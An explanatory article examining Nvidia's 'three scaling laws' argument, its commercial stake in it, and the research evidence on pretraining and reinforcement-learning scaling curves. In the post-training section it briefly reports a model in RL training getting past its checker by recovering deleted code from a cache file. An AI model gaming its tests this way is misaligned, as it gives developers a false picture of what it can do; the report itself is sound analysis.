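# Nvidia's "three scaling laws": pretraining, post-training and test-time compute

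## Huang's claim and Nvidia's stake in it

Nvidia is an American company whose graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel, do much of the world's AI computing. "Three scaling laws" is its name for an argument that Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, has made since November 2024. Huang says more computing power improves AI in three separate ways: larger initial training runs, more training afterwards, and more computation while a finished model answers a question. Huang was chief executive until November 12, 2026, when Nvidia announced his resignation, and the board reinstated him on November 23.

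Nvidia's executives have used the argument to answer reports that AI had stopped improving, and also to explain why customers will need more chips. The argument is that performance rises predictably as developers add computing power, and that demand for chips therefore compounds. The claim about performance could be true even if the one about demand is false.

### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is how many parameters it has. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

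Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

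Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Test-time compute is the compute used on one question during inference, and Nvidia calls increasing it test-time scaling, inference-time scaling or long thinking. A reasoning model has learned in training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses a lot of test-time compute.

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to experimental results to predict a model's performance from the compute, data or model size used. Many scaling laws are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in the input changes the output by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by a tenth. A loss of 1 then falls to 0.9 with ten times the compute and to 0.81 with a hundred times. Halving the loss would take almost four million times the compute. Other fitted curves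 flatten towards a ceiling, a level of performance that they approach but do not pass.

A power law can therefore hold even when each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. This gives a chip seller reason to expect growing orders, though it may also give buyers a reason to stop.

### From one law to three

In November 2024, news outlets reported that new models at the leading AI companies were improving less than their developers had hoped, which cast doubt on the pretraining scaling law, the only well-established one. On Nvidia's earnings call of November 20, Cantor Fitzgerald analyst C.J. Muse asked Huang, in a single question, about the debate over a stall and whether the situation was raising demand for Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Huang answered that pretraining scaling was "intact" and called it "an empirical law, not a fundamental physical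 law", as Computer Weekly's *Nvidia CEO talks up AI post-training, test learning and gigawatts* reported. His description is fair, because an empirical law summarizes measurements and nothing guarantees that it holds beyond the measured range.

In the longer answer, recorded in The Motley Fool's *Nvidia (NVDA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Huang said that pretraining scaling continues but conceded that "it's not enough", and that the industry had discovered two other ways to scale. Post-training had begun with feedback from people and now also used feedback from AI and machine-generated data. Test-time scaling had arrived with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. He said that "as a result of that", demand for Nvidia's infrastructure was "really great".

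Huang said on that call that the last generation of models had ended up at about 100,000 Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, and that the next would start at 100,000 Blackwells. These figures measure the size of computing clusters, not how much the models improved. His argument had also become harder to refute, because a disappointing result from pretraining no longer counted against it if post-training or test-time compute was doing well.

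In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told a research conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because the supply of internet data is finite. Huang took a different view in a keynote at CES, the Las Vegas technology fair, on January 6, 2025. According to Wallstreetcn's *RTX 5090 makes a stunning debut* (2025), he said that the internet produces about twice as much data each year as the year before, and that images, video and sound can all serve as training material.

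Huang also gave the argument its settled form in the CES keynote. A slide in NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights* is headed "From one to three scaling laws". Kinney (2025) reported in *NVIDIA charts a course from agentic AI to physical AI* that Huang said the original law "continues" and compared post-training to having a mentor or coach after leaving school. Huang explained that in test-time scaling, the system decides how much computation to use for an answer, breaks the problem into steps and evaluates several ideas. Kinney ends the summary of the keynote by saying that the three laws are driving enormous demand for Nvidia's GPUs.

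Later that month, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said it had trained for a fraction of the cost and computing power of American models. Nvidia's shares fell heavily because investors worried that companies would need to buy fewer chips (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia's race to win the Super Bowl of AI*, Fortune). The November reports had cast doubt on performance, whereas R1 performed well but alarmed investors because DeepSeek appeared to have used so little compute. If anything, R1 was good news about AI progress but bad news about chip sales, a combination that the phrase "three scaling laws" obscures.

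Nvidia responded by treating R1 as a case of the third law. In the company's explanatory post of February 2025, *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, Briski listed R1 beside reasoning models from OpenAI and Google and wrote that such models need considerably more compute to answer complex questions, so customers would have to expand their computing resources. Briski is right about a single hard question, since a long chain of reasoning takes more compute than a short reply. But this does not address investors' worry about training or establish the total demand for compute, which also depends on how many questions people ask and how little compute a model can use to answer each one.

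The same post is the closest to an official definition of the three laws, but they are not laws in the same sense. For pretraining, Briski cited a research paper and "predictable improvements" from more data, parameters and compute. She wrote that the post-training law "posits" that a model's performance can improve further through a list of techniques, but she gave no curve for it. The list includes pruning (removing parameters), quantization (storing them less precisely) and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), which developers commonly use to make a model cheaper to run. Briski also put best-of-n sampling (generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest) under post-training, then noted that it works as a form of long thinking too. She was more specific about demand for compute, with estimates of around 30 times the original pretraining compute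 for a whole family of adapted models and over 100 times the usual inference compute for a challenging query.

### From March 2025 to a fourth law

In March 2025, at Nvidia's annual developer conference, GTC, Huang said that "almost the entire world got it wrong" on the scaling law, according to the transcript in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. He said the computation now needed was "easily 100 times more" than people had expected a year earlier. To show that the industry was responding, he presented a chart of Nvidia's chip shipments to the four largest public cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, comparing Hopper's peak year with Blackwell's first. The chart measured orders and did not show how a model's accuracy changes with compute. Goldman, reporting on the keynote, observed that faster scaling would benefit Nvidia's revenue.

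By the earnings call of November 19, 2025, the worry had changed again, to an investment bubble. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the three laws "remain intact", according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). She described a virtuous cycle in which the laws and access to compute produce better intelligence, which brings more adoption and profit. Huang cited a text message from "Demis", evidently Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, saying that pretraining and post-training scaling were fully intact and that Google's new Gemini 3 model had benefited. This is hearsay, but it is useful because Google trains leading models and designs its own AI chips, so it has little reason to talk up Nvidia's sales.

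In the results Nvidia published the same day, Huang made the demand claim on its own, saying that compute demand "keeps accelerating and compounding across training and inference", with both growing exponentially. At CES in January 2026, he went through the three phases again and said that each needs an "enormous amount of compute", according to Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*.

In 2026 Nvidia added a fourth, "agentic" law. Agentic AI is the industry's term for systems that plan, use tools such as web search or a calculator, and work through a task in many steps. At CES 2025, Huang had called agentic AI "a perfect example of test-time scaling", according to Kinney's report. By that description, the fourth law is at least partly the same as the third. The number of laws seems to depend on how Nvidia sorts the uses of compute, and adding one doesn't require a new experimental result.

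### What lies between performance and demand

The day after the 2025 CES keynote, a reporter asked Huang about the cost of test-time compute. Some test runs of OpenAI's o3 model had cost thousands of dollars, and the reporter wanted to know what Nvidia was doing to make inference cheaper. According to GamesBeat's *In the future, we will all manage our own AI agents* (2025), Huang replied that Blackwell systems were probably 30 or 40 times better at inference than Hopper systems, while a data center cost about the same, so the cost of a given computation would fall by that factor. He added that the answers models reach by long reasoning would become training data for later models, which would then need less computation to reach the same answers.

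Both effects work against growth in spending. Huang expected the total to rise anyway because people would ask "tougher and tougher questions". He may well be right, but the demand claim depends on this forecast of what people will want and pay for, which curves fitted to model performance don't measure. If efficiency improved faster than demand for AI grew, performance could keep improving along all three curves while customers bought fewer chips.

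Demand for compute is also not the same as demand for Nvidia's chips. Kress told analysts in November 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was adopting Nvidia's systems "for the first time", and Huang on the same call ranked Anthropic's AI second in the world by number of users. Nvidia's own statements therefore imply that Anthropic had reached that position using other companies' hardware.

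### What the sales figures show

Nvidia's commercial interest in the argument can be stated in numbers. Its fiscal year runs ahead of the calendar, so the third quarter of fiscal 2025 ended on October 27, 2024. *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips* (Parvini, 2024) reported the revenue for that quarter. Kress gave the next year's figures on the November 2025 call, and Nvidia announced the latest on November 17, 2026.

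| Third quarter of | Ended | Revenue | Growth over a year | Data center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 94% | $30.8 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% | $51 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 | October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | $107.6 billion |

Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than tripled in two years. In the latest quarter, data centers supplied about 93% of revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion. Nvidia therefore gains a great deal if customers believe that more compute reliably produces better AI.

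The figures are evidence about demand. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected fewer chip orders were wrong about the following two years, when companies with their own money at risk bought chips at a faster rate.

Chip sales are weak evidence about model performance. Buyers order chips before they know how good the next model will be, so orders reflect their expectations, some of which Nvidia has helped to form. They also buy chips to serve existing models to more users. And a large part of Nvidia's business has little to do with the three laws. Kress attributed roughly half of the company's long-term opportunity to big cloud and internet companies moving their existing work, such as search, recommendations and content understanding, to GPUs and generative AI. Huang said Meta had reported over 5% more ad conversions on Instagram from one such system. An advertising business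 would want that gain even if chatbots stopped improving.

Nvidia's revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much compute it sells. Huang told the analysts that Nvidia's part of a one-gigawatt data center was worth $20 billion to $25 billion in the Hopper generation and about $30 billion with Blackwell, so some of the revenue growth comes from earning more per data center. But each new chip does far more computation than the last, so the compute Nvidia sells has probably grown faster than its revenue. The accounts are also subject to some uncertainty, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission has an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The inquiry's focus is unknown, and it could end without charges.

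### Investments in customers

A more specific objection is that Nvidia funds part of the demand for its own products. In *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy*, written for The Wall Street Journal, Uberti, Mollica and Galkina (2026) counted at least 293 deals since 2023 and put Nvidia's investment portfolio at more than $100 billion. More than $48 billion of that was stock in eight listed companies, mostly partners that buy Nvidia's products. Nvidia owns 10% of one of them, CoreWeave, a cloud provider that buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out. Some investors and analysts call the arrangement "circular financing" and worry that trouble at one firm would spread to the others. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, raised the same concern about vendor financing, in which a seller helps its customers pay.

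Nvidia has also taken on risk without buying shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a tally by The Information, a technology news site, showing that Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers as of its July quarter. These included promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to buy computing capacity. The guarantees help newer cloud companies borrow money for data centers and the Nvidia chips that go into them. Shares in three such companies, including CoreWeave, fell 15 to 20% in a single week that October, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%, a sign that lenders saw a serious risk of default.

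Huang defended the investments on the November 2025 call. He said they all serve to extend the reach of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and to deepen technical work with the companies. He described OpenAI as a once-in-a-generation company and expected extraordinary returns from Nvidia's stake in it. When an analyst asked how much of the coming build-out would require vendor financing, Huang replied that customers' financing "is up to them". He argued that the large cloud companies could pay for much of the build-out from their own cash flow, and that other industries and national governments would raise their own funds. Uberti and colleagues reported that a year later Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was proud of its role in supporting the industry and would stay disciplined about future deals.

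The amounts suggest that the objection is partly right. Nvidia's portfolio is worth roughly one quarter's revenue, including any rise in share prices since it bought in, so its investments cannot account for most of what it sells. Analysts expected the largest cloud companies alone to spend about $600 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Kress. The guarantees support the objection more strongly, because they help the customers least able to pay from their own earnings to borrow money that lenders might otherwise have withheld. Sales to those customers are weak evidence of what compute is worth to a buyer who bears the full risk.

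Huang's claim about performance can still be true even though Nvidia sells the chips. Researchers at AI companies, not Nvidia, fitted the curves behind the pretraining law, and those companies have to pay for the chips.

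## Pretraining: gains from larger training runs

### Two papers and their disagreement

The pretraining law dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell along a smooth power law as they increased model size, data or compute, as long as the other two were not bottlenecks. A model's shape, such as its depth and width, mattered much less. With the best allocation of compute they found, each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11%.

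Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with more compute can use it on a bigger model or more text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five and a half times as large, trained on less than twice as much text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow to about 3.2 times its previous amount. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained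 on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the OpenAI team had erred by using the same training schedule for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than necessary. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and traced the gap between it and Hoffmann's to other details, including how the OpenAI team had counted the compute in a model's last layer and tuned its smaller models. Once they corrected these, their results agreed with Hoffmann's. The 2020 curve was smooth over a wide range but still a poor guide to how developers should spend their money.

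### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their experiments in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from the finite amount of training text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

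Here is what the formula gives for Chinchilla, and for larger models that divide the extra compute equally between size and data:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
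| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 0.07, the next by 0.05 and the one after that by less than 0.04. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the last and brings about 70% of the previous improvement. Gains shrink this way even when the law holds perfectly, because more compute reduces the two penalties but does not change E. Disappointment with a new model is therefore weak evidence that the law has failed.

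The coefficients are less certain than their number of decimal places implies. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's figures and got a different best fit, with E at about 1.82. Their fit gives losses of 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89 for the first three rows, so a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by even less than under the original fit.

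The formula also shows how much compute a better method can save. It predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, which a model with Chinchilla's ratio of training data to parameters could reach with less than a third of Gopher's compute.

### What a lower loss is worth

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that researchers calculate loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which raised the typical probability of the right token from about 14% to about 16%. This small advantage multiplies with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the better model gives the correct text a probability roughly 200,000 times as high.

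The formula predicts loss, so showing that a larger training run makes a model more useful requires separate evidence. Loss is an average that counts every token equally, but most tokens in a proof or a program are routine and a few determine whether it works. The benefit of a lower loss therefore depends on which tokens became easier to predict. Two models with the same loss can also differ in how well later training has taught them to use what they know.

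### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The November 2024 press reports of a stall concerned models the public could not try. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the first good public test. OpenAI called it its largest and best model for chat and a step forward in scaling up pretraining, but did not disclose how much compute it used for training. The system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, gave only a different measure, a more than tenfold improvement in "computational efficiency" over GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that each 0.5 increase in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute.

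Many users found the improvement in GPT-4.5 hard to notice. OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for it as for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. Within two months of GPT-4.5's release, the company announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are more favorable to GPT-4.5. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' data, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's test text, against 0.904 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, a reasoning model whose pretraining loss was about the same as GPT-4o's. The larger run seems to have produced a real improvement, although differences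 in post-training may explain some of the ten-point gain. But OpenAI got a larger gain from reinforcement learning, without another pretraining run at that scale.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, released that August, took less compute to train than its predecessor, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was not a larger pretraining run, and is therefore not evidence about whether such runs had stopped working. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. OpenAI's base models (models as they stand after pretraining) did stall, then, but at least partly because OpenAI chose to put its compute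 elsewhere.

### The supply of text

A shortage of text, on which Sutskever based his prediction that pretraining would end, would be a harder obstacle. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, over 200 times what Chinchilla was trained on, and projected that developers would exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. By Hoffmann's formula, even an infinitely large model trained once on the whole stock would have a loss of about 1.73, so the data limit would keep loss slightly above E. Developers can still do a great deal of pretraining before they run out of text, because using the whole stock would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute if model size and data were scaled equally.

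Developers can also stretch the supply of text by repeating it. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but the value of repetition declined after that. At the rate training runs have grown, this postpones the shortage by a few years.

Synthetic data, which is generated by models, has no such fixed limit, but its quality is disputed. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that rarer material gradually disappeared when each generation of models was trained on the output of the last. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding synthetic text to the original data, instead of replacing it, avoided the collapse. The second setup is closer to what a sensible developer would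 do, so collapse is probably avoidable, but a synthetic token may still be worth less than a new human one.

Nvidia's answer, which Huang gave at CES, is that models can also learn from images, video and sound. Briski made the same argument but didn't estimate how much a given amount of video improves a model's writing, mathematics or code. There is no reason to expect it to help as much as the same amount of text would.

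### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released the measurements that outsiders had lacked. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that pretraining is the source of the intelligence that other techniques harness, and that companies should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki supported the proposal with OpenAI's own record, even though this showed competitors where the company stood.

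The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and OpenAI tested each one on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The chart shows log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. The values are below 1 because code is more predictable than ordinary web text, so they can't be compared with Hoffmann's.

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before then and 0.156 per year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, but its loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, continues the drop. The ratio depends on how one draws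 the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

Under a standard scaling law, loss should have been falling more slowly. If compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's improvement is a little smaller than the last, as in the table above. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If fourfold growth had produced the slow decline, a developer would have to fit seven years of growth into one to make loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone. That would mean multiplying compute by about 16,000, which would take more chips than anyone has.

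One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model from around the breakpoint as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the assumption of steady fourfold growth is wrong for OpenAI, and the ratio of seven is large partly because the earlier period was so poor. The average over the whole record would then be a better guide to the future than the slope since February.

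Anthropic, which published its own loss record on December 4, had no comparable pause, so its figures offer a check on the catch-up explanation. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, is at 0.237. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, so loss has fallen about twice as fast since April. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's flat earlier years may account for part of the difference. This fits the catch-up explanation well, though a doubling would still be more than the scaling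 law predicts from steady growth.

Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide progress in the early years and make the line look too flat. It would not explain a steep fall among models that share a tokenizer. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact, doubts it, and adds that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The test also covers only code. Raschka mentions that developers are still working out how much code to include in the training data, and a larger share could lower loss on code more than loss in general.

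Neither of two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, turned sharply upward at the time of the break in loss, according to Techkoll. METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use a long output, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stands still, as they did before 2026. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's analysis of open-weight reasoning models (those whose parameters anyone can download), provides some support for this. Among models with the same perplexity, used as a measure of pretraining quality, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

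### Compute or better methods

Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but he would still like to see it plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without that change, the chart can't be used to test the scaling law. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's curves describe what happens when developers add compute to a fixed method. A better method moves the whole curve down, which can produce results that beat the law, and a plot against time mixes this effect with the effect of added compute.

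Evidence from Anthropic suggests that better methods account for much of the gain in model capability. McCandlish, now the company's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, according to 机器之心. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25. So these models are far more capable than GPT-4 with at most about five times the training compute. Kaplan, who first published the scaling law with McCandlish and others and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had come to dominate, so that a run's total compute is a much worse guide to ability than its loss.

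In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the sources of progress experimentally. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better model recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. This also addresses the worry about running out of text, since careful selection gets more out of each token.

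Patel and Han's largest runs, however, used only 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a leading model. This matters because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design that activates only part of the network for each token gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, Patel and Han's experiment probably understates the contribution of model design, and some of the gains that seem to come from better methods are available only to developers with a lot of compute.

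Huang was therefore right that pretraining would keep improving models, but larger training runs are only part of the reason. This may matter less for Nvidia's sales than it seems, because a company could keep its largest training run the same size for years and still buy more chips to research how to improve it. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

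## Post-training: gains from reinforcement learning

Nvidia's second law covers much more than reinforcement learning. Some techniques on Briski's list mainly make models cheaper to run, and best-of-n sampling isn't training, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

The estimate of around 30 times the pretraining compute measures total demand from many customers, so it is not a performance curve either. Briski wrote that a popular open model can have hundreds or thousands of derivatives, which other organizations adapt to their own needs. If there are 1,000 derivatives, each uses on average 3% of the compute that went into pretraining the original, and a larger total doesn't make any single model better. Of everything on the list, reinforcement learning has the best claim to a scaling law, because researchers have fitted curves to its results and tested their predictions.

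### Learning from checkable answers

RL works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) uses a typical setup. At each step, the model attempts 48 mathematics problems 16 times each, writing up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of solution per attempt. A checker gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so each success is 1.5 above it and each failure 0.5 below. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, and the updated model moves on to the next batch.

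If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, describes one way to produce them. An AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the program's original tests. The model sometimes found workarounds, in one case recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. A rising RL score can therefore partly reflect skill at getting past the checker.

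Huang used this kind of training at GTC 2025 to explain why the industry needed so much more compute. According to Rev's transcript, he multiplied hundreds of topics by millions of examples, hundreds of tries and tens of thousands of tokens per try, and got "trillions, and trillions of tokens". The total depends on whether he meant millions of examples overall or for each topic. Using the lowest value for each quantity, a million examples overall, with 100 tries each and 10,000 tokens per try, would produce one trillion tokens, a little less than the text DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. A million examples for each of 100 topics would produce 100 trillion tokens, a third of the estimated stock of public human writing.

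Both totals are plausible for a large company but far above the usual scale of published research. One step in Khatri's standard setup produces at most 11 million tokens, so a trillion would take more than 90,000 steps. Huang's multiplication also gives only the amount of computation needed for training, not how much the model improves.

### An S-shaped curve

To measure the improvement, Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters and held back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 steps, they recorded the share of its attempts at these problems that were correct. Their curve for this score is:

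R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score after an amount of RL compute C, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. (A and B have different meanings here than in Hoffmann's pretraining formula.)

Take an invented example with a starting score of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.70, B equal to 1 and a midpoint of 10 units of compute:

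| RL compute | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.245 | |
| 10 units | 0.45 | 0.205 |
| 100 units | 0.65 | 0.205 |
| 1,000 units | 0.695 | 0.04 |

A tenfold increase from 100 units would add only 0.04 to the score. A developer who stopped at 100 units would have seen two equal gains and might expect a third, which would take the score to about 0.86.

In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the S-shaped curve to the first half of the run, and the second half closely matched the prediction. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the actual score leveled off near 0.65. A power law of the kind researchers use for pretraining, fitted to the same data, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. When they left out more of the early measurements, the power law's prediction fell to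 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645.

This is the best evidence for a second scaling law, but the prediction covered only a doubling of compute. A test with a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, extended the curve to almost three times the compute. A company planning to use a hundred times as much RL compute would be extrapolating far beyond the range anyone has checked.

Different recipes also led to different ceilings. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts, of up to 32,000 tokens, and larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the final level. Llama 4 Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute. Each ceiling therefore applies to one combination of model, data and method, and developers can raise it. It's less clear which choices matter most, because when Khatri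 and colleagues removed the components of their finished recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. The removals mainly affected how efficiently the model learned.

### Other curves for the same process

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did find a power law. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. A model's error rate was proportional to C^(−k), and the exponent k grew with the number of parameters N:

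k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

As model size increases, k approaches the limit K, reaching half of it at size N₀. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps. Llama 3 models followed a curve of the same form.

A power law in the error rate has no ceiling below a perfect score, so it seems to contradict Khatri's result. Tan's runs probably stopped before their scores leveled off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the measurements almost perfectly, because scores usually level off only at amounts of compute beyond most research budgets. Predictions were reliable up to twice the measured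 compute in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

Company reports of steady gains also don't show how close performance is to its ceiling. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Such a climb is an achievement, since RL runs often become unstable, but it can occur whether the ceiling is near or far.

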